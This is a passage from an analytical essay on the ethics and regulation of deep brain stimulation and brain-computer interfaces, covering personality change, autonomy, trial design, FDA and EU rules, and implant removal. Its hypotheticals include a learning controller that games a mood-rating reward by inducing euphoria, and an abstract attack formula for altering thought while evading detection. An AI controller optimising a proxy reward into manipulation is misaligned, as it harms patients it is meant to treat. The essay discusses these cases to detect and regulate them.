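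Controlled comparisons are more reassuring. *Neuropsychological outcomes comparing deep brain stimulation and best medical treatment* pooled four studies with 683 patients, in which clinicians rated mental state, behaviour and mood. The average difference between deep brain stimulation and the best drug treatment was −0.09 points (95% confidence interval −0.38 to 0.21), so there was no reliable difference. But an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If 5% of patients became 4 points worse and the rest improved by 0.2 points, the average would change by only 0.01. For depression, five studies gave such different results that a single average means little.

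The evidence on impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, is mixed. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) found that most studies reported fewer of these disorders after surgery than before. But patients often take less dopamine medication after surgery, and that medication can cause impulsive behaviour. Comparisons with the stimulator on and off avoid this problem, and their results were less consistent. In *Psychiatric Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, 14 people scored 29% lower on anxiety after a year of stimulation but 9% higher on impulsiveness. The study compared them only with their own earlier scores, so either change might have a cause other than the stimulation.

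### Whether the danger is overstated

Some ethicists think the literature exaggerates how much DBS changes personality. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) reviews 77 works from ten years of debate. Of these, 65 were literature reviews, commentaries and similar texts, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 contained original quantitative data. It also reports the criticism that influential texts rely on a few studies and misread them. A patient who struggles to adjust to life without severe symptoms may seem to have a new personality. The disease, a change of medication or an earlier psychiatric illness can also produce changes that people blame on the device.

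Deli and Green (2024), in *Deep Brain Stimulation for Consciousness Disorders; Technical and Ethical Considerations*, cite a critical review that reached a similar conclusion. Starke and colleagues also think ethical worries have sometimes gone further than reality justifies. But they found that the interview studies focused on usability and paid little attention to whether users felt in control or saw themselves differently. These studies therefore provide little reassurance that such changes are rare.

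The critics make a good case that DBS doesn't usually change who a person is. But the Dutch case is strong evidence that stimulation settings can impair a patient's insight, because the man's insight returned when his doctors changed the settings. A clinic needs to find out whether a particular setting is affecting a particular user, which it can't learn from a low average rate.

### Treatment, side effect or manipulation

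Asking why an influence continues helps distinguish manipulation from treatment and side effects. Treatment aims at an effect that the patient has agreed to. A side effect is a by-product that nobody wants for its own sake. It becomes manipulation when a person maintains it, or a training process reinforces it, because it serves a goal the user has not accepted. Defining manipulation as any influence that a person has not agreed to or cannot notice would be too broad, because it would include accidental side effects that a patient misses.

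Stimulation can count as treatment even if the patient does not feel every pulse, but the patient should know what the device is supposed to do to their mood and be able to find out what it has done.

Suppose a clinician increases stimulation to relieve a patient's stiffness. The patient becomes elated, sleeps four hours a night, spends her savings and refuses to let anyone change the setting. So far, this is a side effect. If she understands the risks and can weigh them, the clinic should take her preference seriously even if her family dislikes it. If the elation has impaired her ability to weigh them, her approval is poor evidence that the setting is good for her. The side effect would become manipulation if the clinic knew her judgment was impaired and kept the setting because delighted patients rate the clinic highly.

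A controller can manipulate someone without anyone intending it. For example, a man might agree to treatment for depression with a controller that is rewarded for higher daily mood ratings. The controller finds a setting that makes him euphoric, and his ratings rise from 4 to 9. He agreed to relief from depression, not to euphoria, and training reinforced that setting only because it raised his ratings. If his ratings had risen to 7 and he had gone back to work, the same algorithm would have been treating him successfully. An assessor therefore can't distinguish manipulation from treatment by examining the algorithm alone.

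A company could also select for influence over its users through ordinary product testing. Suppose a headset maker with monthly subscriptions tries two stimulation programmes and keeps the one people use longer. They may use it longer because they sleep better, or because they feel low whenever they stop. The company is manipulating its users if it knows that both programmes help equally and chooses the one that makes stopping unpleasant without telling them. Earning money from longer use is not manipulation in itself.

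### When the device affects the user's judgement

Doctors usually ask patients whether a treatment suits them, but a brain stimulator's settings may influence the answer. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, note that impulsivity and changes in self-esteem are often more obvious to caregivers than to patients.

Relatives can be wrong too. Shaw and colleagues describe a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome, which causes involuntary movements and sounds, who felt more "normal" after DBS, while her family worried about changes in her political and religious views. Families may regret the loss of traits that a patient is glad to lose. A family's concern is a good reason to investigate, but it does not settle whose view is right.

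Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, point out that treatment can affect both whether patients are able to make a decision and which option they choose. They argue that because DBS is reversible, doctors should use this effect to learn what patients really want. A doctor could, for example, ask the same question at two settings. If the answer stays the same, the doctor can have more confidence in it. If it changes, the answer given without stimulation isn't automatically the authentic one, because pain, depression or severe stiffness can also distort a decision.

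Pugh and colleagues explain why philosophers disagree about such cases. They distinguish practical autonomy, the ability to carry out one's plans, from decisional autonomy, the ability to make decisions in light of one's own desires and plans. Someone who switches off a Parkinson's patient's stimulator may stop him from going for a walk without changing his wish to go, while someone who alters his impulses may change that wish.

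One hypothetical patient, Betty, has anorexia and has agreed to deep brain stimulation. She eats better with it but then wants to stop the stimulation, because she sees anorexia as part of her identity. Her worried parents consider taking control of the device. On an internalist view, a desire is Betty's own if she endorses it after reflection, so she is acting autonomously if she wants to eat while the device is on and endorses that wish. An externalist also asks how the wish arose. Betty might reasonably object to a wish that came from stimulation she had refused.

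The internalist test is hard to use as a safety check, because a device that changes how people reflect might lead them to sincerely endorse the change. The externalist test at least depends on facts that a clinic can record, such as who chose the setting, for what purpose, and whether the patient agreed beforehand.

Pugh and colleagues compare the Dutch patient's decision to a Ulysses contract. In the legend, Ulysses has himself tied to a mast so that he can hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. The patient, while competent, chose to give up some of his competence later because he cared most about not being bedridden. That decision is still his own despite his later mania.

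Another of their examples is Carl, whose stimulation makes him hypersexual. He uses it only at home, but a hacker turns it on while he is in town, and he harasses someone. Afterwards he wonders whether he can ever be sure that his actions are his own. On one view of freedom, people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. On that view, an insecure implant makes its user less free even before any attack. A reliable record of who changed the stimulation and when would help someone like Carl answer his question.

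### How closed loops differ from drugs

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert argue in *Ethical issues relating to deep brain stimulation for psychiatric disorders* that psychiatric DBS raises no ethical issues beyond those raised by drugs and psychotherapy. Drugs can have large effects. In *Low-frequency activity in the subthalamic nucleus informs about the acute neuropsychiatric state*, 14 people with Parkinson's disease averaged 9.1 on a scale of their momentary mental state before taking their medication and 43.5 afterwards, with their stimulators off both times. Illness can also change personality. Deli and Green argue that insisting on an unalterable personality would leave some patients to suffer when drugs had failed them.

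This is a good argument against banning devices that affect mood, but it is less helpful for detecting harm. Someone who takes a pill knows when they took it and may notice that they feel reckless an hour later. A closed-loop controller can change the dose many times a day in response to signals the user cannot feel. The user doesn't decide on each change and has little chance of connecting it with a change in mood. Long-acting injections and conventional DBS also work without a new decision every day, but their dose doesn't keep changing in response to the brain.

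Pugh and colleagues ask, without answering, whether replacing a patient's judgement with an algorithm, even with the patient's consent, always respects autonomy more than control by a well-meaning person without consent. Deli and Green are more optimistic. They think adaptive stimulation can strengthen autonomy because it responds to the patient's own body and behaviour outside the hospital, but they want very close monitoring when patients have difficulty communicating.

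Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, separates operational, strategic and moral autonomy. Richter argues that machines can carry out tasks and adjust their plans, but only people can be morally responsible for what they do, so patients can delegate the first two kinds of autonomy to a device without losing the third. This makes good sense for tremor, where the controller chooses the pulses and the patient decides where to go. It is less convincing for mood, because a change in mood can affect which goals seem worth pursuing. A patient whose controller adjusts mood should have regular chances to reconsider the treatment, preferably with the device at more than one setting.

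### Attempts to define security for the mind

In *A Mathematical Framework for the Problem of Security for Cognition in Neurotechnology*, Bagley and Petritsch (2024) try to describe these threats as precisely as cryptographers describe threats to data. They represent a mental state as a long list of beliefs, preferences and other features. Each item, which they call a "cogit", determines how likely a person is to give each answer to a question. They borrow mathematics from quantum theory because it can describe how the order of questions changes the answers, but they do not claim that the brain works by quantum physics.

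In their framework, a "readout attack" identifies someone's mental state against their will, and an "alteration attack" changes it. The attacker in an alteration attack can already influence brain activity and has a model of how that activity relates to thought. The attacker wants a large effect on the person's thoughts but only a small, inconspicuous change in brain activity. In simplified form:

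attacker's score = closeness to the intended mental state − λ × change in brain activity

Here λ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Defenders should try to make small changes easier to detect because, under this formula, that forces the attacker to settle for less influence. But Bagley and Petritsch report no experiment, and we can't tell from the formula how much a real device can change someone's judgement before a monitor would notice.

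Their calculations also show that long lists of answers can distinguish people well. Even if a quarter of 1,000 recorded answers are wrong, the record still matches the right person much better than a random person. Detecting a small change in one person is harder. Suppose someone answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions twice, and each recorded answer has a 25% chance of being wrong. Even if the person's views stay the same, the two records will differ on about 375 questions, give or take 15. If a device changed the person's real answers to 20 questions, the expected number of differences would rise by only 5. To detect such a change, a clinic would do better to ask a few relevant questions repeatedly.

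*Approximating the Mathematical Structure of Psychodynamics* (Bagley and Khoshnan, 2025) presents diagrams that show how thoughts, events and conversations change a mental state. The paper bases these states on observable answers, but leaves a full method for estimating the changes to a later paper. In July 2026, Bagley and colleagues described security protocols for cognition as work in progress.

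*Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* (Hailee Carter, 2026) takes a policy approach. It defines "cognitive sovereignty" as the strategic capacity to protect neural processes from outside interference, and proposes protecting the mind as critical national infrastructure. Governments could adopt this as a goal, but clinics would still need something to measure.

Clinics also lack a dependable brain signal for impaired judgement. *Basal ganglia neurophysiological markers of non-motor symptoms in Parkinson's disease* found 21 studies that looked for brain signals of symptoms other than movement problems. The median study had 12 patients, and only one of the studies examined hypomania, a milder form of mania. For now, clinics have to look mainly at what users say and do.

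### Comparing the user with an earlier self

Sremic and colleagues recommend a thorough psychological assessment before implantation and long-term monitoring afterwards. The first assessment should record the person's mood, sleep, spending, impulsive behaviour and values. Without that record, relatives and doctors have to rely on memory to judge whether the person has changed.

A baseline can show that something changed, but often not why. In *Changes in sensor recorded activity patterns and neuropsychiatric symptoms*, five patients had much lower average scores for anxiety and depression after DBS than before it. Their average dose of Parkinson's medication had also fallen by 62%, so either the stimulation or the lower dose could have affected their scores. The baseline also describes someone who is already ill, so a difference from it may be a recovery. Some patients say DBS has brought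 back the person they were before their illness.

Relatives can add information that patients miss, especially if the clinic interviews them separately and asks about specific events. "How many hours did he sleep?" is more useful than "Has he changed?" Richter warns that patients and researchers may mean different things by "autonomy". Plainer questions, such as whether users trust themselves when using the device, reduce this problem but do not remove it.

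The clinic can compare these reports with a log of the stimulation. *Psychiatric Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease Patients* linked psychiatric changes to the position of the electrodes, not to the total energy delivered. The log should therefore show which contacts were active as well as how strong the pulses were.

Closed loops make such logs easy to misread. Suppose a controller stimulates only on bad days and raises the patient's mood from 3 to 5 out of 10. On good days it stays off, and the patient's mood is 7. The log will show an average mood of 5 with stimulation and 7 without it, so a helpful treatment will look harmful. To find out what the stimulation does, someone has to vary it for reasons unrelated to the patient's mood.

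### What twelve paired periods can detect

In a single-patient trial, the patient tries two settings several times in random order. Neither the patient nor the person rating the results knows which setting is active. Hidding, Gulberti and colleagues (2017) used the same principle with 12 patients in *Impact of Combined Subthalamic Nucleus and Substantia Nigra Stimulation on Neuropsychiatric Symptoms*. Their randomised, double-blind trial compared two kinds of stimulation and measured apathy, fatigue, depression and impulse control.

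Suppose a clinic wants to know whether setting A makes one patient more impulsive than setting B. It plans 12 pairs of weeks, each with one week on A and one on B. A relative keeps a daily record, and after each pair the clinic notes which week was worse. If the settings have the same effect, either week in a pair is equally likely to be worse. The sign test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as one-sided as the one observed.

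Twelve coin tosses have 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences. Setting A comes out worse at least 10 times in 66 + 12 + 1 = 79 of them, and setting B does in another 79. The probability of a result this one-sided by chance is therefore 158/4,096, or 3.9%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. A nine-to-three split would not be enough, because chance produces a split at least that uneven 14.6% of the time.

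The table shows how often the trial would reach 10 out of 12 if setting A really were worse.

| Chance that A is worse in any one pair | Chance that the trial detects it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 90% | 89% |

The trial will usually find a strong, consistent effect but miss a modest one, so a negative result does not prove that the setting is harmless. The trial can also miss a single disastrous decision, or a lasting change that affects both weeks equally. The clinic should choose one main measure beforehand, because testing ten unrelated measures in this way would give it about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

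Comparing stimulation with no stimulation would often reveal which one the patient was receiving, because the tremor would return when stimulation was off. The clinic should instead try to compare two settings that control movement equally well. A learning controller must also stop learning during the trial, or the clinic will be testing something that keeps changing. If a patient becomes manic, the doctors should change the setting at once rather than wait for 24 weeks of data.

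### Reviewing the goal and recording wishes in advance

An outside reviewer can find some kinds of influence without examining the user's thoughts. For a learning controller, the reviewer needs to know what is rewarded, which settings the controller now selects most often, and how outcomes that the reward leaves out have changed. For the man whose controller made him euphoric, rising mood ratings alongside falling sleep would be a warning sign. For the headset maker, the reviewer should see the tests used to decide which programme to keep, and ask users how they felt after they stopped using it. The reviewer's pay should not depend on sales or hours of use. Such a review can expose a bad goal but will miss harms that nobody has measured.

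Users can also say in advance which changes they would not want. Someone might write: "If I sleep less than four hours for three nights and my sister thinks something is wrong, return me to my last approved setting for two weeks. Then ask me again." This instruction specifies an observable event, a trusted person and a temporary response. People would disagree about what an instruction to intervene "if I am no longer myself" meant.

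Deli and Green note that without advance directives, doctors find it hard to respect the earlier wishes of patients with impaired consciousness. Stating wishes in advance could also help people with movement disorders or depression. A patient can forbid an effect in advance or permit it, as the Dutch patient did.

But people can change their minds for good reasons. Even if the woman with Tourette's syndrome had once said that she never wanted her religious views to change, it would be wrong to let her family alter her treatment just because those views had changed. Some writers reviewed by Shaw and colleagues argue that doctors should respect the person both before and after DBS. Advance wishes should therefore usually lead to a pause and a new conversation, and should concern serious harm more than opinions. Shaw and colleagues also report that many patients remember key consent information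 poorly, so the clinic should go through the document with them again from time to time.

### The privacy cost of protecting the mind

Bagley and Petritsch suspect that nobody can reliably protect a mind against alteration without reading some of its activity. They also think the strongest protection against readout may require adding noise to brain activity, which would slightly alter that activity. They see no way yet to test this conjecture.

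The checks produce a very private record of someone's sleep, spending, moods and family disagreements, which an insurer or an opponent in a custody case might want. Brain recordings could add to this record. *Low-frequency activity in the subthalamic nucleus informs about the acute neuropsychiatric state* links signals from implanted electrodes to patients' momentary mental state. A manufacturer that collected all this to check for manipulation would also have the information it needed to manipulate users more effectively.

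The clinic should therefore start with the least revealing check that could answer its question. The 12-pair trial needs only 12 results, one for each pair, showing which of the two weeks was worse. The relative can send the clinic just those results and keep the diary at home. The clinic can limit closer monitoring to the weeks after a change of setting, when a new effect is most likely to appear, and delete the details once it has decided.

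Some users will still prefer a small risk of unnoticed influence to having someone watch their moods, and a competent person can reasonably make that choice. If the clinic suspects that the stimulation has influenced a patient's refusal to be monitored, it can ask again with the device at another setting that the patient has already agreed to try.

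## Approving, updating and withdrawing a device

Protecting a neural interface costs money, and a company can avoid much of that cost unless a regulator can refuse its product. The rules depend mostly on where the company sells the device and what it claims the device does. An EEG headband is a medical device if its maker says it detects seizures, but it may be a wellness product if it is marketed for relaxation.

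### Security as a condition of sale

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has made cybersecurity a legal condition for selling a "cyber device" since 2023. A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that an attacker might exploit. In its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA treats a device as able to connect to the internet if it has Bluetooth, a USB port or even magnetic induction, in which a coil outside the body passes data to an implant. Almost any brain stimulator that a clinician can reprogram is therefore a cyber device.

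The maker must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing flaws after sale. It must also have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems, such as its update server, are secure. The FDA's guidance on how to meet these requirements isn't binding, so a company may use another method if it satisfies the law. The statute doesn't list the protections an implant needs, so the FDA's reviewers have to judge whether a particular design is secure enough.

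A company must meet section 524B when it applies to sell a device or to make a change that needs a new application. An older implant can stay in use without meeting it if the maker never files a new application. Section 524B also does not cover applications to test an unapproved device on people, for which the FDA has separate, non-binding recommendations. This gap is significant because most people with an implanted BCI are trial participants, and the ethics boards that review such trials rarely include a cybersecurity expert.

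A trial device can also gain new connections before it reaches the market. *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* (Shryock, 2026) reports that trial participants may now connect their own laptops, tablets and phones to the company's implant through a system called Convey, without separate FDA permission for each one. This gives participants more independence, but the FDA no longer checks each computer, so Convey has to remain safe even when it is connected to a laptop with malware.

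### Approving a model's future changes

The FDA traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that this suits AI poorly because developers expect to keep changing their models, and significant changes generally require another application. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out the listed changes without applying again.

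The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current, non-binding guidance on what to put in such a plan. The maker should describe each change, explain how it will develop and test the change, and assess the effect on safety and effectiveness. The December 2024 version discusses "local adaptations", which differ between devices to meet the needs of a clinic or an individual patient. The maker should state what justifies a local change and how often changes will happen, which could be once a year or continuously. The software may install changes automatically, but the FDA is cautious about this and suggests that makers set firm boundaries on automatic changes.

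A plan could let a speech decoder recalibrate itself as its user's brain signals drift, or let an adaptive stimulator adjust its thresholds within limits set by a clinician. Every change must stay within the device's intended use, so a plan could not let a Parkinson's stimulator begin treating depression. A controller that learns freely by trial and error would also be hard to approve this way, because the FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the maker may not know in advance what the controller will learn.

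Testing is harder when a model adapts to one person. Suppose a plan lets a speech decoder replace itself overnight if the new version gets at least 45 of 50 test words right. A version with a true accuracy of 85% would still pass about 22% of the time by luck. If the device tested ten such versions, each on fresh words, at least one would pass about 92% of the time (1 − 0.78¹⁰). Requiring 180 correct words out of 200 would cut the chance for a single version to about 3%, but the user would have to produce 200 words. A plan for one patient should therefore limit the number of attempts as well as set a pass mark, and keep the previous version available.

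A maker will probably need a new application if it departs from its plan, and will usually need one to change the plan. If the FDA and the maker cannot agree on a plan, the FDA can approve the device without it. When a device reaches the market by resembling an earlier product, the law requires its maker to compare it with the version of that product that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a series of small updates could become the standard for the next device without a full review.

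The rules for AI are less settled than those for cybersecurity. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their whole life. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency hopes to finalise it in the 2027 fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 AI-enabled devices authorised for sale, but as of June 2026 none appeared to use generative AI.

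In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. According to the law firm Katten, the paper covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, and it is neither draft nor final guidance. A speech BCI that relies on a large language model to choose words seems to fit that description. The FDA can already refuse such a device under general device law, but there is no specific standard for how often the model may replace the user's words.

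### European device law and the AI Act

In the European Union, an implanted brain stimulator or BCI for medical use belongs to the highest risk class, and an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI in a medical device automatically counts as high-risk if the device needs such an assessment. Industry groups wanted only medical device law to apply, but the EU kept both laws.

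The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July and now in force, amended the AI Act and delayed its high-risk duties. These duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education. Device law continues to apply in the meantime, so the delay affects duties specific to AI, such as those on training data, logging and human oversight.

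Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also mentions a grace period. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. That could leave some implants outside the new duties for much of their working life. For models that keep learning, the AI Act has a provision similar to the American change plan. Changes that the maker defined in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification.

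The 2026 amendment also narrowed what counts as a safety component. According to Taylor Wessing, AI that only assists the user or improves convenience will no longer be high-risk just because it is inside a regulated device, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A company would have a weak case for calling sentence completion in a speech BCI just a convenience if the user also relies on the BCI to describe symptoms or refuse treatment, because a fluent but wrong sentence could then cause physical harm.

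### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act already applies to both medical and consumer devices. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or only its effect.

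Recital 29, part of the Act's introductory text, states that "machine-brain interfaces" could make such manipulation easier because they give more control over the stimuli a person receives. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a headset-controlled game in which AI secretly trains the player's brain to reveal sensitive information such as bank details. The Commission adds that the ban does not target brain interfaces in general. Only the article is binding, but the recital and guidelines help courts and regulators interpret it.

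The ban would be hard to apply to the subscription headset from the previous section, whose maker keeps a programme because users feel low when they stop using it. A regulator would have to prove that the programme distorted a decision and that the harm was significant. Paying for one extra month probably would not count as significant harm, but severe withdrawal symptoms might. Recital 29 also protects lawful medical treatment given with proper consent. If a controller made a depressed patient euphoric, a regulator would therefore need to consider what the patient had agreed to as well as how the controller behaved.

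### Wellness products

Roberts and Deoras (2026) explain in *Refresh on General Wellness* that the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for low-risk products sold only for general wellness, such as relaxation or stress management. Those rules include quality standards, review before sale and incident reporting. A meditation headset could therefore give many of its users misleading feedback without its maker having to report anything to the FDA.

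Roberts and Deoras give the example of a neurostimulation product that claims to improve memory. This is a general wellness claim, but the product is not low-risk because electrical stimulation can endanger the user. The same reasoning should apply to the sleep mask whose server exposed other users' brain recordings, since it also delivers electrical pulses. A headband that records EEG and responds with sound is harder to classify because it influences the sleeping brain without electricity, and the FDA's examples of non-invasive sensing mostly cover pulse, blood pressure and blood chemistry.

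The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the updated policy, issued in January, does not specifically address AI-enabled products. It also distinguishes two kinds of exemption. The FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for low-risk hardware and could reverse that choice. But Congress removed software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA cannot regulate that software as a device.

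European device law covers consumer stimulators that send electrical currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity, even if the maker claims no medical purpose. A wellness headset that only records brain activity is usually outside device law, although EU data protection law still applies to the recordings.

### Laws on neural data

Four US states have added neural data to their privacy laws, according to *When Thoughts Go Digital* (Mathews and Kim, 2026). Colorado acted first, in 2024. It requires companies to get consent before collecting neural data and to assess the risks of using it. California and Connecticut also classify neural data as sensitive, and Montana extended its genetic privacy law to cover data from neurotechnology. All four laws require companies to secure the data.

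These laws bind companies, but their definitions leave gaps. Colorado protects neural data as "biological data", which the law limits to data used or intended for identifying someone. A company that used EEG only to estimate a customer's mood might argue that the law does not apply. The state laws also regulate how companies handle data, not what a device does to the brain, so a company could protect its users' recordings and still stimulate their brains badly. General consumer law can help there, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers about any product.

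In September 2025, US senators introduced the MIND Act, which would direct the FTC to study neural data and recommend how to regulate it. Even if Congress passed the bill, users would gain few new protections until lawmakers or regulators acted on the study.

Chile went further and amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete brain data collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of the company's headsets. The case shows that a court can use such a provision against a company, but it was about recording and storage, so it did not test how the constitution applies to stimulation.

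China's 2024 ethics guidelines for BCI research and UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology cover both recording and stimulation. Neither is legally binding, though a government can turn the principles into law. Companies are separately bound by China's device and data laws.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Reading from the brain | Writing to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 524B | Yes, when a maker applies to sell a cyber device | Yes | Yes |
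| EU device law | Yes | Medical devices | Medical devices, and non-medical electrical or magnetic brain stimulators |
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | Yes, since February 2025 | Only as part of harmful manipulation | Yes, if AI distorts behaviour and significant harm is likely |
| AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices | From 2 August 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| Neural-data laws in four US states | Yes | Yes | No, only the resulting data |
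| MIND Act | No, it is a bill | Would order a study | No direct protection |
| Chile's constitution and court ruling | Yes, in Chile; the ruling binds the parties | Yes | Protected in principle, but not tested in this case |
| China's 2024 ethics guidelines | No | Yes | Yes |
| UNESCO's 2025 recommendation | No | Yes | Yes |

The binding laws protect consumers better against the misuse of recordings than against subtle influence. Electrical stimulators are the main exception, because regulators already recognise their physical danger.

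### Reporting harm and fixing flaws

Once a medical device is on sale, its maker must report serious incidents. In the United States it generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again, but only five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. The EU allows 15 days for most serious incidents, ten for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and two for a serious threat to public health.

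Harms go unreported when nobody connects them with the device. A patient who gambles away his savings may blame himself, and a clinician who replaces a failed implant without examining it may never suspect an attack. When an AI assistant sends the wrong email, usually no one is injured, so device law might not require a report. From August 2028, the AI Act will also require makers of high-risk medical AI to report serious breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. These might include some privacy failures that wouldn't have to be reported under device law because no one was hurt.

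Under section 524B, makers must release fixes for known, unacceptable flaws on a regular and justified schedule. They must release fixes as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. The FDA also advises makers to assess every version still in use, including those no longer sold, because different versions can have different flaws.

The law requires makers to make patches available, but patients aren't protected until their implants are updated. If 2,000 patients need a clinic visit and their clinics can together update 50 implants a week, the last patient will wait 40 weeks. Publishing the details of the flaw at the start would help attackers during that time, but saying nothing about it would prevent patients from taking precautions such as switching off the radio. A maker can reduce this conflict by immediately telling patients and clinics what to do and withholding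 the technical details until most implants have the patch.

Software support for some implants will also end while patients are still using them. The FDA recommends that makers plan how to transfer the security risk to users at that point and warn them that it will probably grow. This makes sense for a hospital monitor, which can be replaced, but not for someone who would need surgery to replace an implant that otherwise works. Mathews and Kim advise makers to tell users how long support for each update will last. Patients should know this before an implant operation, because it may affect which device they choose or whether they want one.

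### Registries

Incident reports show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because they don't count the people who had no problem. A registry that follows everyone with a device can count them. If none of the first 60 people in a registry had a certain complication, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, so companies with small trials would learn much more by combining their results.

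Tu proposes a common record for implanted BCIs that starts before surgery and continues until the device is no longer used. Every study would collect the same small set of data, with additions for each type of electrode. A new symptom or fault would trigger further investigation to confirm it and find its cause. Tu says the system still needs testing at several centres, independent judgement of the cases, and advice from participants and carers.

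The record should also include the software version and any recent change to the model. If ten people's speech decoders become less accurate in the same week, investigators will want to know whether all ten had just received an update. Safety researchers have usually focused on wounds, blood vessels and hardware, where a software update matters less.

The FDA may need more power to monitor AI devices after they are sold. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told the agency to assess whether its legal authority is sufficient, while some argue that its existing powers are flexible enough. For implants, mandatory participation in a registry would be more useful than another general statement about monitoring, because it would produce numbers that doctors and patients could compare.

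### Removing an implant

Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, reviewed 100 publications about removing neural implants. Medical complications led to removal in 83 of them. Infection was the most common complication, with reported rates from 1.6% to 46.7%. Faulty hardware was a reason for removing or revising the implant in 44 publications, and lack of benefit in 26. The publication counts don't show how many patients were affected, so they don't mean that 83% of removals have a medical cause. Two-thirds of the publications were about DBS and only seven about BCIs, so they are also a weak guide to how BCI users will fare.

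The studies are difficult to compare because researchers use the word "explantation" for different things. Only three publications defined it. In 44 publications, it did not always mean permanent removal and could include replacing a battery or reinstalling the system. A registry would need to record these events separately, since a planned battery change is very different from losing treatment permanently.

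Removing a device can be dangerous even when the surgery goes well. Vooijs and colleagues describe a few people with Parkinson's disease who became critically ill after their DBS systems were taken out, with near-fatal disturbances of heart rate and blood pressure. Removal can also cause psychological harm. One woman felt confused, disoriented and anxious after losing an experimental device that predicted seizures. A participant in a depression trial described removal as losing the treatment she felt was keeping her alive.

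Some patients want to keep a device that has failed by its official measure. One woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder got no relief from her symptoms but became noticeably happier, and she asked her doctors to continue the stimulation. Her happiness might have been a benefit worth keeping or an effect of the device on her judgement. Her doctors would have needed checks like those in the previous section to tell which.

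Vooijs and colleagues also discuss "forced explantation", in which patients feel unable to influence a decision to remove the implant. A sponsor may have good reasons to end a trial, such as safety or lack of money. But a participant who agreed to test a device did not necessarily agree to lose one that works for her. Trial consent forms should state who decides what happens to the implant when the trial ends, whether the participant can keep it, and what support she will get if she does.

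### When the maker fails

A duty to supply patches gives users little protection if the company closes. More than 350 people had received retinal implants from Second Sight when it nearly went out of business in 2020, and they could no longer rely on it for repairs. Autonomic Technologies, which made a nerve stimulator for cluster headaches, collapsed in 2019. Neither company made DBS systems, but a person with an unusual speech BCI could lose support for it in the same way.

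If stopping the supply of a device could cause serious harm, EU law now normally requires the maker to tell the authorities, suppliers and health services at least six months before it stops. That gives clinics time to stockpile parts or plan replacements, but nobody has to take over the company's servers. A decoder that runs in the cloud can stop working on the day the company stops paying for the computers, even if the electrodes still work.

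Liability law covers only part of the cost. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They allow claims for medically recognised psychological harm and for defects caused by missing security updates. But a patient whose implant still works but needs a new battery may have no defect to claim for, and a bankrupt maker may be unable to pay.

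In the United States, the sponsor of an implant trial generally has no legal duty to pay for new batteries, continued care or removal after the trial ends. The cost may fall on an insurer, a hospital or the participant. In 2025, China's health insurance authority created separate price categories for implanting and removing BCIs. These clarify what a hospital may charge but do not guarantee that insurance will cover it.

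A regulator could require companies to set aside money for removal and several years of support before they implant the first device. Companies could also deposit their programming software and technical documents with an independent organisation, which would release them if the company failed. These measures would make trials more expensive and might stop a small company from starting one. Without them, though, participants' health may depend on the company's survival, and they will usually have little recourse if it fails.

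### New rights or existing law

The woman who lost her seizure-prediction device is the subject of an ethical analysis, cited by Vooijs and colleagues, of whether removing such a device might violate rights to "psychological continuity" and "mental integrity". These are among the proposed "neurorights", which also include mental privacy and the freedom to decide what happens to one's own mind.

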